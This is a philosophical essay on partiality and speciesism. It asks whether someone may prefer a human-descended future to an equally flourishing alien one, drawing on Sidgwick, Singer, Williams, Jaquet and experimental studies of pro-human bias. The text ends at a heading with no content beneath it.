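# Favouring a Human Future over an Equally Good Alien One: Loyalty, Speciesism and AI Successors

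## The choice between a human future and an equally good alien one

Most people care more about their own children and friends than about strangers, and most moral philosophers think at least some of this favouritism is justified. The ethics of partiality studies which ties justify special concern, and how much. Family and friendship are the usual examples, but Lange's survey of the field, *The Ethics of Partiality*, also lists ties to colleagues, compatriots and members of one's own species as candidates.

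Shared species rarely affects how we choose between people, since every person anyone has met so far is human. But it would matter a good deal if the far future could belong either to humanity's descendants or to an alien civilization that would flourish just as much. Some philosophers hold that humans may prefer their own descendants in that case, roughly as parents may prefer their own children. Others reply that the preference is as arbitrary as racism. Jaquet (2025) reports in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* that animal ethicists commonly think speciesism in general is immoral in the same way as racism, and for the same reason.

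### The test case

Suppose someone alive today must choose which of two futures comes about. The two are identical for the next thousand years. After that, in the human-descended future, the biological descendants of present humans, however much changed, spread through the galaxy. In the alien future, the last human generation freely decides to have no children, and its members live as long and as well as they would have otherwise. A civilization with no ancestry in common with life on Earth then arises and settles the same region of space. That civilization never arises in the human-descended future.

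From that point on, each future contains one trillion lives with a welfare of 10 units each, for a total of 10 trillion units. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. The two futures' art, knowledge and justice are equal in worth but differ in kind. Alien music, for example, need not sound like ours. No one now alive fares better in one future than in the other, the chooser gains nothing from the decision, and no one else ever learns of it.

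The many stipulations serve to isolate one consideration, as controls do in an experiment. People who prefer a human future usually argue, for instance, that humans would be happier or kinder than whoever replaced them, or that someone would suffer during the replacement. All such reasons compare amounts of something, and here the amounts are equal, so the only reason left to favour the human-descended future is that its inhabitants are ours.

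The nearest precursor in the literature is a pair of rescue cases in Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu's *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016). In each, a rescuer has time to save only one of two occupants of a burning building. In Case One, the occupants are a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial who can think, plan and reflect as well as any of us. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu judge that the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial. In Case Two, an ordinary human with the same capacities as the extraterrestrial replaces the unconscious one, and they find it at least plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. The comparison is useful because it separates a being's capacities from its relation to the rescuer. The capacities decide Case One, but they are equal in Case Two, so any reason to prefer the human there must come from the rescuer's relation to her.

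The choice between futures has the same structure as Case Two, except that the inhabitants of the rejected future never exist. An alien left in a burning building dies, and the rescuer fails to meet its claim to help. Nobody is left in that position by the choice between futures. Partiality towards humans therefore faces a weaker objection than it does in the fire, but the reason for it may also be weaker, because there is no actual human being to be attached to.

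### Four questions to keep apart from it

The test case has no attackers and no victims, though discussions of aliens easily turn to invasion. If an alien fleet arrived to kill the living, people could resist in self-defence, just as they could resist a human army, so nothing would follow about whether species matters.

A second source of confusion is doubt about what aliens would be like. The essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that, if humans died out, extraterrestrials or some other successor would settle space with worse results than humanity's descendants would have achieved. That is a good reason to want humans to survive, but an impartial observer could share it, because it depends on a forecast of how good each future would be. The test case stipulates that the two futures are equally good, so anyone who still feels that the alien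 trillion would be colder or emptier is judging a different case.

We can judge whether a preference for humans is defensible without knowing whether aliens exist, just as a childless person can judge whether parents may favour their children. The likelihood of aliens does affect a separate question, which is how much would be lost if humanity died out.

Finally, most writing on speciesism is about whether animals have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake, and how much. *Humanism* (2019), for example, defends the view that human beings have a claim on our concern, and rights against us, that other animals lack. The aliens in the test case differ from cows and octopuses on the point that usually divides the two sides, because although they aren't human, they have every capacity that anyone has proposed as the ground of full moral status.

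### The terms of the dispute

Partiality means giving extra weight to some individuals because of how they are related to oneself. A father is partial if he spends Saturday at his daughter's football match when a stranger's child would have appreciated a spectator more. Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, notes that the word's first meaning in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is "unduly favouring one party", and traces its bad reputation to courts and public offices, where favouritism is a fault. He thinks the same does not hold for the rest of life.

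Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests or equal lives, whoever has them. Bernard Gert, whose analysis appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), argues that people are impartial only in some respect and towards some group. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can treat her children alike and the job candidates alike, while doing far more for her children than for anybody else's. In the same way, a person can weigh all human lives equally and yet prefer humans to aliens. The principle that everyone counts the same therefore can't decide between a human future and an equally good alien one until we know who "everyone" includes.

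Pugh and colleagues define a reason of partiality as one that comes from an attachment valued for its own sake, and that would not exist without the attachment. In their example, two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other. Plausibly, you may save your brother, although you would ordinarily have to save the two strangers.

Such reasons are agent-relative, which is to say that they refer back to the person who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the idea, which comes from Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, through a phone call that would cheer up a friend. The reason to call might rest on either of two principles:

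- If an act will make *someone* happy, then any person *p* has reason to do it.
- If an act will make *p's friend* happy, then *p* has reason to do it.

On the first principle, the friendship is incidental, and calling an equally lonely stranger would be just as good. The reason is agent-neutral. On the second, the "p" inside the condition ties the reason to the caller, so a passer-by who isn't the lonely person's friend has no such reason. Agent-neutral value gives every agent the same reason to promote it. For example, ending a toothache has agent-neutral value, so anyone with painkillers has reason to hand them over.

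Philosophers use "person" here to mean a being of any species with capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning. A neighbour who regrets last year's holiday and plans a better one is a person, and so is Superman, who comes from another planet. In a lecture reported in Practical Ethics' *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan used Superman to argue that most of us are "personists" and not speciesists, because no one thinks that Superman matters less for being of another species. The example shows that we grant Superman full standing, but not whether we would rescue him or a human first from a fire.

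Speciesism is favouring members of one species merely because they belong to it. Someone who is appalled by a child's pain but shrugs at equal pain in a pig, only because it is a pig, is a speciesist. Philosophers disagree about whether speciesism should be defined as wrong. Peter Singer, who made the word famous, defined it as a prejudice or bias. Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, defines it as *unjustified* disadvantageous consideration or treatment, which makes it wrong by definition. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) follows Jaquet in preferring a purely descriptive sense, since a loaded definition rules out in advance that speciesism could be justified. The descriptive sense is better for the test case because it lets a defender of the human-descended future accept the label and ask what is wrong with being a speciesist. Under Horta's definition she has to deny being one,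 and the argument becomes a dispute about the word.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many lives may lie in it. Someone who donates to research on preventing pandemics centuries from now, rather than to a local clinic, may be acting on this view. The test case takes its scale from longtermism, but longtermism doesn't settle which future to choose, because both contain a trillion lives.

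### How strong the preference is

Two people who both choose the human-descended future may disagree about much else. Their differences would show if we raised the welfare of the alien lives and left the human ones at 10.

Some people treat being human as a tie-breaker that matters only when all else is equal, so they switch to the alien future if its lives contain 11 units of welfare each. Others give human lives extra weight. If they count human welfare one and a half times, the 10 units in each human-descended life count as 15, and they prefer the alien future only if its lives contain more than 15 units each. Still others give the human future an overriding priority that no amount of alien flourishing can outweigh.

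| Welfare per alien life (human lives stay at 10) | Impartial chooser | Tie-breaker | Extra weight of 1.5 | Overriding priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | indifferent | human | human | human |
| 11 | alien | alien | human | human |
| 16 | alien | alien | alien | human |
| 1,000 | alien | alien | alien | human |

The weight of 1.5 is only an illustration, but weights like it are familiar from personal life. Lange suggests that you might permissibly give two units of happiness to a long-standing friend instead of five to a stranger. If a weight explains why this is permissible, the friend's happiness counts at least two and a half times as much as the stranger's.

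Hardly anyone who has thought about partiality for humanity claims that it gives our species an overriding priority. Pugh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to such partiality, say it yields "only very weak reasons". They add that one might rank these reasons behind every reason based on the beings' own qualities, so that they could only break ties. They also cite Jeff McMahan, who doubts that species membership matters in this way at all, and holds that if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for our own kind. An overriding priority needs a much stronger argument than the rescue in Case Two can provide, because that case is a tie.

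### Permitted, required, or better

The chooser's friends might also defend her decision in different ways. One says that she was free to favour humans or not. Another says that she had to favour them, and that choosing the aliens would have been a kind of desertion. A third says that the human-descended future is the better outcome.

Lange distinguishes permissions of partiality from duties of partiality. Permissions allow us to do less than the impartial best for the sake of ourselves or those close to us, while duties oblige us to put those close to us first. Common sense recognises both. A mother may skip a charity shift to see an old friend, but she must feed her children. A person can accept either without the other, so someone might hold that humans are free to prefer their descendants and that a person who chose the aliens would do nothing wrong.

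Neither view implies that the human-descended future is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality points out that theories that permit favouritism do not make the agent's own interests objectively more valuable than other people's. They allow her to treat those interests as especially important *to her*. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being must aim at the good in general. Nagel grants the first claim but questions whether it should dominate our decisions, given that each of us has a life of our own to lead. Someone who follows Nagel can consider the two futures equally good and still have her reason for picking one.

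A simple way to tell whether someone favours the human future out of loyalty or because they think it is better is to ask what an alien should choose. If the reason is loyalty to one's own kind, the alien has a matching reason to choose aliens, and a human who believes in such loyalty should think no worse of the alien for acting on it. If the human-descended future is better, the alien ought to see this too, and has a reason to choose it even though it contains no aliens. This second claim is agent-neutral in form, although it favours humans. It is much harder to defend in this case, because the two futures are stipulated to be equal in everything that ordinarily makes one outcome better than another. A person could still accept the claim and reject a duty to act on it, if she thinks that we are not always obliged to bring about the best outcome.

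A strict impartialist, who thinks we must always produce the best outcome, has no objection to choosing the human-descended future when both futures are worth 10 units, because they are equally good. But she objects to choosing it because its inhabitants are human. Similarly, an employer with two equally good candidates may hire either, but not because one is white. Even at the tie, people disagree about whether "because they are human" is that kind of reason or is more like "because she is my daughter". A second disagreement arises only when the alien future is better, say at 11 units: whether the chooser may still act on that reason, even though the outcome would be worse.

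## The case that favouring one's own species is arbitrary

The impartialist who objects to choosing the human-descended future *because* its inhabitants are human owes an explanation, since most of us let a good deal of favouritism pass. Her argument draws on two books a century apart, Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). For the test case it runs like this:

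1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of any other.
2. Anyone deciding what to do should therefore give equal weight to like interests, unless those who have them differ in some morally relevant way.
3. Species is not a morally relevant difference.
4. The two futures contain equal amounts of good, and the species of their inhabitants is the only other difference that could matter.
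5. The chooser therefore has no reason to prefer either future.

The conclusion is indifference, so she could settle the matter by tossing a coin.

Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, traces Singer's critique to Jeremy Bentham's rule that each counts for one, and to Sidgwick's principle, the first premise above. Sidgwick reached this principle by an analogy with time. A sensible person may worry less about next year's toothache because it might never happen, but not merely because it is a year away. Sidgwick thought that whose good it is, like when it occurs, is not in itself a reason to care less about it. He allowed an exception where we have special grounds to expect more good from one choice than from another, but there are none in the test case.

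Sidgwick took the principle to be self-evident. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer do too, and in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) they defend it against critics such as Bernard Williams, who denied that there is any cosmic point of view. They trust a basic moral principle most when it seems self-evident on careful reflection, when other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and when neither evolution nor any other process unconnected with truth can explain its appeal. They think Sidgwick's principle meets all three conditions, the last of which matters a great deal for the preference for a human future.

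The second premise is Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which allows beings with different interests to be treated differently. We do a dog no wrong by withholding a vote it can't use, but if a kick hurts the dog as much as it would hurt a child, the dog's pain counts just as much. Nobody in either future exists yet, and one might object that merely possible beings have no interests to consider, but whatever we decide about that must apply to a trillion possible humans as well as a trillion possible aliens.

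The third premise is the disputed one, and it is ambiguous. It may mean only that humans don't matter more than other persons, or it may also mean that a human has no reason to favour other humans. The argument works only on the stronger reading, because otherwise the chooser could accept that the aliens matter equally and still pick the humans out of loyalty. Most of what critics of speciesism have written supports the claim that humans don't matter more. It is less clear how much of it counts against favouring humans out of loyalty.

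### The comparison with racism and sexism

Richard Ryder, an Oxford psychologist, came up with the word "speciesism" in 1970. A year later he argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms for sorting living creatures, largely by appearance, and that prejudice based on either is illogical in the same way. Singer makes the comparison without relying on vagueness. Racists and sexists give less weight to some people's interests because of their race or sex, though neither changes how much a broken leg hurts or how much a ruined career matters to the person whose career it was. Species doesn't change this either. Jaquet reports that the philosopher James Rachels considered racism and speciesism inconsistent because both treat relevantly similar cases differently.

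Someone who favours humans over animals can always reply that the two are not relevantly alike. Carl Cohen, who defended experiments on animals, called the analogy with racism a mistake because species differ in morally important ways and races do not. Jeff McMahan rejects speciesism but thinks that suffering usually does more damage in a human life, because human lives have more psychological depth and unity. A dispute about cows can therefore turn into a dispute about cows' minds. The alien case avoids this because the aliens' capacities equal ours by stipulation. Cohen's objection does not apply, and anyone who still favours the humans must say that species itself, or sharing a species, makes the difference.

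*Slandering Speciesism*, an essay defending the ordinary belief in human brotherhood, argues that the comparison with racism still fails. It says people have always thought that being human is enough for full moral standing, but never that it is necessary. They would accept the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as equals, for example. The equivalent belief about race is that belonging to my race is enough to make someone my equal, but not necessary, and the essay considers that belief harmless. It argues that some favouritism is harmless too, giving the example of its author, who donates to a Jewish charity and whose stepsons donate to the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. In its view, such loyalty becomes harmful only when people also believe that outsiders deserve little regard.

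The chooser in the test case adds nothing of the kind, so this is a good reply to anyone who accuses her of despising aliens. But suppose she had to choose between two equally happy human futures that differed only in race, one all white and the other all black. In each, the missing group had freely decided to have no children, so nobody was harmed. Most of us would still think badly of a white chooser who picked the white future because it was white. So the absence of victims isn't enough to show that the preference for a human future is acceptable.

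A defender might say that we suspect contempt in the racial case because contempt has usually accompanied racial preferences, whereas no one has a history of despising aliens. That may explain why the racial choice feels worse, but it doesn't show that species is a better reason than race. To show that, the defender needs something that humans share with one another but not with aliens, and that matters in the way a family's or a community's life together does. Defenders usually propose shared history.

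### Kagan's objection

Shelly Kagan's Superman example suggests that most of us aren't speciesists, but he has also asked what would be wrong with someone who was. Calling a view a prejudice is partly a claim about how people hold it. Someone who has carefully considered the arguments and still thinks human interests count for more has a philosophical position rather than a prejudice. That position may be false, but so may any other that ultimately rests on what seems right after reflection.

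Singer's principle doesn't obviously refute such a person. Jaquet reads Kagan's objection as a dilemma, according to the abstract in *New paper of F. Jaquet, « What's Wrong with Speciesism »*, from GREEA, a research group in environmental and animal ethics. On one interpretation, the principle of equal consideration has counterexamples, and on the other, Singer's argument begs the question. If the principle is that like interests always get equal weight, many people would reject it because they think a murderer's comfort counts for less than an innocent person's. If the principle is instead that like interests get equal weight *unless* there is a relevant difference between those who have them, as in the second premise above, the murderer is no longer a problem. But the argument then has to assume that species is not a relevant difference, which is what a speciesist denies.

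One answer from critics of speciesism is that the other biological features we can think of, such as skin colour, sex and weight, don't affect how much consideration a person is owed, so it would be surprising if species did. This gives some reason to doubt speciesism, but a speciesist can reply that species is the exception. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Jaquet quotes in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, called his preference for humans "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it".

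Jaquet, in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, gives a different answer to people who defend speciesism by pointing to something that usually goes with being human. He argues that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature. If the ability to reason matters, it justifies favouring beings who reason, whatever their species. The same principle applies to Kagan's own view, which gives special standing to persons and to those who could have been persons. The aliens are persons, so they have that standing in full. Kagan has shown that the third premise needs an argument, but his view gives the chooser no reason to prefer the human-descended future.

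### What people favour when they favour humans

If the case for preferring humans rests on intuition, it helps to know what causes that intuition. People might put humans first because humans are cleverer than animals, or because they are human. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations in six experiments, whose final samples totalled 1,919 American adults. Participants judged which of two individuals in urgent need, or in one study which of two groups, should get help. In most of the experiments they answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant that either choice was equally right, or that the rescuer should flip a coin.

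One experiment asked 253 people about humans and chimpanzees of varying intelligence, some of them enhanced beyond the ordinary human level. When the two had equal mental capacities, 70.0% of participants put the human first and 3.1% the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53.3% still put the human first and 28.9% the chimpanzee. Mental capacity affected people's choices but did not fully explain their preference for humans.

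Some philosophers think that an individual's standing depends on what is normal for its species, which would explain why a severely disabled human has the same standing as anyone else. To test whether ordinary people reason this way, the researchers then told some of the 559 participants that Atlans, an imaginary alien species, are typically as intelligent as humans, and told others that Atlans are typically about as intelligent as monkeys. A third group read about actual monkeys. Across a mix of pairings, 55.1% put humans ahead of the intelligent Atlans and 60.2% put them ahead of the less intelligent ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In the third group, 85.3% put humans ahead of monkeys.

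The gap between monkeys and simple aliens is another reason to use aliens rather than animals as a test. People seem to discount animals for being animals as well as for not being human, although Caviola and colleagues call their evidence for this exploratory. Studies of animals may therefore overstate how strongly people would favour a human future over an alien one.

A later experiment bears most directly on loyalty, because it varied the rescuer's species. The 214 participants judged what a human or an Atlan rescuer should do, and some of the choices involved a second alien species, the Bredlans. All the individuals in need had equally advanced minds.

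| Rescuer | Individuals in need | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | human, Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | human, Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Human | Atlan, Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan | human, Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

Anyone who thinks that humans simply matter more should want the Atlan to save the human, but only 13.6% of participants did. About three times as many thought the Atlan should save its fellow Atlan, as we would expect if they believed that members of any species should be loyal to their own. But more participants wanted humans to save humans than wanted Atlans to save Atlans, so not everyone applied this belief evenly. Participants also slightly favoured the human when an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, though it owes neither of them loyalty. Caviola and colleagues conclude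 that people hold both attitudes, loyalty to their own species and a belief that humans have greater value in themselves, but that only a minority holds the second.

An earlier experiment with 394 participants found a similar pattern using chimpanzees instead of aliens. When participants had to choose between the two groups, 79% said that a human rescuer should feed trapped humans before chimpanzees of similar ability, and 60% said that a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees first.

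These results fit the impartialist's picture less well than the headline about speciesism suggests. A large share of people are impartial between humans and equally intelligent aliens, and many of the rest sound more like parents favouring their own children than like racists. But the scale measured one common view poorly, the view that a rescuer may favour her own species but doesn't have to. Someone who holds it doesn't believe that she *should* save the human or that she *should* flip a coin. The experiments also all concerned existing individuals who need help, not whole futures.

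Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, which of two sinking boats they would save. With one human in one boat and one dog in the other, 85% of the adults saved the human and 8% the dog, while 35% of the children saved the human, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When there were a hundred dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults still saved the one human. The researchers repeated the study with 61 children and 64 adults, this time asking what a man who always does the right thing would do. The results were similar, so the children weren't just reporting that they like dogs.

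Dogs are less intelligent than humans, and children might care less than adults about intelligence. To control for this, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told participants about a magical snowfall that had made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. They tested 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. They scored a choice to save the human as −1, the monkey as +1 and indecision as 0. For a clever human and an equally clever monkey, adults averaged −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain, while children averaged −0.14 and −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries tended to save the monkey, but adults still leaned towards the human.

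So the strong adult preference isn't there from the start, at least among the mostly urban Western children in these studies. Wilks et al. suggest that adolescents may pick it up from their society.

### Whether evolution explains the preference away

In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet tries to break the deadlock between people with opposite intuitions by asking where the pro-human intuition comes from. This is a debunking argument, which attacks the source of a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. In his example, Pam comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table, then remembers that she has eaten mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. There may still be a kangaroo in the kitchen, but what she sees is no longer a reason to think so.

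A debunking argument needs a claim about what caused a belief and a claim that the cause is unreliable. Jaquet's earlier *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* traced the belief that animals matter less to the discomfort of people who think it wrong to harm animals needlessly but eat them anyway. It argued that they adopt the belief to ease this discomfort. Even if that is true, because people don't eat aliens, it can't explain a preference for humans over them.

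The later argument can, because its explanation is tribalism, our tendency to favour members of our own group. Even arbitrary groups can trigger this tendency. In an experiment by Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel, people who knew they had been grouped at random would accept less money for their own group to stay ahead of the other. Some evidence suggests that we also treat "human" as this sort of group. In a study by Tendayi Viki and colleagues, British participants matched animal words with French names more often than with English ones. Caviola adds in *The Psychology of Speciesism* that people who score high on speciesism also tend to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia.

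Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust tribalism as a guide to morality. First, it evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate within groups of a few thousand, and it would have done so whether or not members of one's own group really mattered more. Second, it has a bad record, which includes racist beliefs and discrimination in hiring. In one well-known experiment, employers invited applicants with typically white names to interview 50% more often than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names.

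The studies of children complicate the causal explanation. Children favour their own groups among humans by preschool age, so if the adult preference for humans came directly from the same instinct, we would expect it to be strong early on too, and it isn't. Perhaps the instinct is innate and culture teaches us which groups to apply it to. Jaquet's argument would still work, since a belief that people absorb because it suits their group is no more trustworthy than one they inherit. But the argument would then depend less on evolution.

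A larger difficulty is that Jaquet argues against the belief that humans matter more, which the loyal chooser doesn't hold. She believes only that she has a reason to favour her own. Tribalism could easily produce that belief too, but so could whatever makes parents put their children first. Jaquet raises this objection himself, noting that most of us think we really do owe more to family and friends than to strangers, and that these beliefs seem to come from the same tendency.

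Partiality towards family can be defended on the grounds that parental love has a different origin from tribalism, so the racist's errors are no evidence against it. Natural selection favours parents who look after their offspring, because offspring carry their genes, and this happens even in many animals that have never lived in anything like a tribe. This defence works if the objection to tribalism is its record, but not if the objection is that evolution shapes our attitudes regardless of moral truth, since that also applies to parental love. A critic who accepts partiality towards family but rejects it towards species should therefore rely on tribalism's record. She can point out that the record is worst where the group is huge, its members are mostly strangers and they recognise each other by their looks, all of which is true of humanity. A defender of partiality towards humans can answer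 that the worst of the record consists of contempt and cruelty, and that a preference between two equally good futures involves neither.

Impartial concern faces the same test. Guy Kahane, a philosopher who also worked on *Humans first*, warns debunkers to check that their own beliefs don't have similar origins. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think Sidgwick's principle is safe, because natural selection would hardly have favoured creatures who cared as much about strangers as about their own young. Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that this doesn't rescue their argument. The conviction that suffering is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that mind pain avoid injury. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits this conviction, which leaves nothing to be impartial about. If we may keep the conviction despite its origin, then we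 need a reason beyond partiality's evolutionary origin to give partiality up.

Even the sense of fairness may have a similar history. Caviola and colleagues speculate that people evolved a wish to look fair because it attracted partners for cooperation, and that granting other species the right to favour their own is one way to look fair.

A general appeal to evolution therefore discredits too much to help either side. The narrower appeal to the history of tribalism is more useful. People have felt as strongly about race as the chooser feels about the future being human, which gives her a good reason not to rely on the strength of that feeling alone. But as in the case of Pam's mushrooms, this only removes a piece of evidence. It doesn't show that shared species is no reason for loyalty. If the chooser can say what humans share that is worth being loyal to, her argument still needs a reply.

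## Bernard Williams and the aliens who would remove us

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, one of Sidgwick's critics, denied that the chooser has to say anything of the kind. He thought "they're human" could be a complete reason, and argued for this in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. It ends with kind, well-informed aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us.

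Williams was writing mainly against Singer and mainly about how we treat animals, so his arguments have to be adapted to apply to a choice between two equally good futures. Some of them no longer work once adapted.

### Mattering to us

Williams rejects the old assumption that human beings have some definite degree of importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who celebrated the dignity of man thought we were very important. Luther thought man was wretchedly fallen, but also that God cared a great deal about the fall. Williams finds the same assumption in Bertrand Russell, who lamented how small and short-lived we are compared with the universe, and so put our importance close to zero. Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, meaning a standpoint that belongs to no one in particular and from which things matter absolutely. If so, human beings are neither important nor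 unimportant in the scheme of things.

That leaves our own point of view, from which human beings matter a great deal. Williams argues that people who put humans first need only think that humans are more important *to us*. He says critics of speciesism are mistaken when they suppose, as they sometimes do, that such people must think humans are more important absolutely. Someone who chooses the human-descended future can also say that humans are more important to us, without claiming that this future is better.

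This answers one charge against her, but it supports her less than it may seem to. Course notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that if all our judgements come from the human point of view, so does the judgement that humans don't matter more. When Singer gives an alien's pain the same weight as a human's, he is a human being saying what he cares about, just as Williams is, so rejecting the cosmic point of view favours neither of them. Williams himself says that concern for other animals is already a human disposition, and cites the dictionary definition of "humane" as evidence.

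Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, doubts that the cosmic point of view has gone away. He thinks Williams confuses where value comes from with how much we take into view. To Kahane, taking the cosmic point of view just means considering everything. Someone who believes that all value has its source in human attitudes can still do that, just as someone who believes that mathematics is a human creation can still calculate the age of the universe.

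If Kahane is right, the first premise of the impartialist's argument survives. It requires only the view of a person who considers both futures together and ignores nobody in either, and she would find them equally good. It doesn't require a universe that cares about anyone, though Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" sounds like what Williams rejects. Kahane adds that a thing's significance, unlike its value, depends on what else exists, so humanity might matter enormously if we are alone in the universe. That gives neither future an advantage, since a single civilization settles the region in each.

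### "It's a human being"

Another charge against the chooser is that her preference is a mere prejudice because she has no reason for it. Williams replies with the example of a fire. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we mobilise everything we can to rescue them, without first asking what they are like. Singer would replace "human being" with the capacities that make someone a person, and would check for them in each individual. Williams asks why those capacities should count as reasons when being human does not. If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because a world containing them is simply better, then Singer is relying on cosmic importance after all. In *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's notice for a lecture of the same title, Williams said that the critics of speciesism are the ones who try to project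 human attitudes onto the universe.

He also thinks the preference for humans is structured differently from racism. Few racists, he observes, have treated "he's black" as a reason in itself. At first they discriminated and felt no need to explain why. Later, when challenged, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep the system going. People who favour humans do so openly, as when they speak of human rights, and they don't usually justify it with further facts about humans. Such facts wouldn't help much anyway, since it is hard to see what our literature and technology have to do with whether we may eat cattle or spray insects.

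Julian Savulescu, one of the philosophers behind the two rescue cases, replied that these are accidents of history. A racist could use race exactly as Williams uses humanity, as a basic reason that rests on no further one, and a humanist could offer bad rationalisations, such as the claim that humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on this point. Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and he admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

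Grau is right about the essay, but on his reading the difference doesn't help the chooser defend her choice. Suppose the white chooser who picked the all-white future makes no claims about anyone's intelligence and just says, "Because they're white." His reason now has the same structure as hers, but we think no better of him. A reason can therefore be bad even if it is basic, sincere and openly stated.

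Williams has another way of separating species from race, which may defend a preference for humans over cows but not over the aliens in the test case. Animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about his relations with black people would already be prejudiced. But aliens could ask us for a justification and argue with the one we gave. Williams recognises this, and says that their arrival would raise an altogether new sort of question for the human prejudice.

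The fire case may not show that we care about humans as such. Pugh and colleagues repeat a variation of Savulescu's in which everyone in the building is permanently unconscious. Far fewer of us would send every available fire engine, which suggests that in the original case we were responding to the victims as persons, and that the word "human" mattered because nearly every human we hear about is a person. Grau replies that our practices show a concern for humanity that goes beyond concern for capacities like thought and feeling. His example, from the philosopher Cora Diamond, is that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or feel, so its capacities can't explain why we treat it with respect.

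Both observations seem right, but neither settles the choice between equals. We presumably wouldn't eat a dead extraterrestrial who had lived next door to us for years, so we may respect the dead because we shared a life with them rather than a species. And since everyone in Williams's building is human, our eagerness to rescue them doesn't show that we would put them ahead of anyone else.

Jeff McMahan concedes that it is hard to justify treating dead humans and dead animals differently if only an individual's own properties count. He then asks whether we should question the theory or the practice. He is willing to put theory first in other cases too. Williams thought there was something crazy about the idea that we should police nature to reduce the suffering animals cause one another, whereas McMahan has been inclined to think that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous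 species. Diamond (2018) argues in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* that Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects with his criticisms of moral theory in general.

This is a disagreement about method, and Grau doubts that either side will ever persuade the other. It matters less for the test case than for animals. Someone who trusts practice over theory can appeal to our old and settled habit of putting humans before cows, but we have no such habit with equally intelligent aliens.

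### What "human" means

Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or to which creatures can interbreed. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species can't be what matters to us.

Grau instead argues that although the biologist's concept of a species may carry no moral weight, the everyday concept of a human being is older than biology, and people formed it from the ways they live with and respond to one another. That concept would extend to the silicon people, so the example doesn't show that being human is unimportant. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against his critics, and Grau notes that Patrone too doubts that Williams had a simple biological category in mind.

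The reply succeeds against Savulescu, but if "human" in the sense that matters means something like "one of those we share a life with", biological descent doesn't guarantee that someone is human. Some inhabitants of the human-descended future might have changed so much that they seem less like fellow humans to us than a silicon neighbour does. A defender of the chooser can use the everyday concept to answer the charge of arbitrariness, but she then has to show that it covers people living a thousand or more years from now.

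Savulescu also objects to the theory of reasons he finds behind the essay. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. Savulescu says that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits among a person's motives, and thought deliberation and imagination could change them. Indifferent parents may therefore well have a reason to care. And if some reasons don't depend on anyone's motives, as Savulescu believes, one of them might be a reason to favour humanity.

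Even so, Williams's theory doesn't make loyalty to humanity a duty for everyone, though it allows people who care about their species to act on that loyalty. Suppose a second chooser thinks hard about the two futures, feels no pull towards either, and would feel none however long she reflected. On his theory, she has no reason to pick the humans and can toss a coin without making a mistake.

### The observer who feels everything

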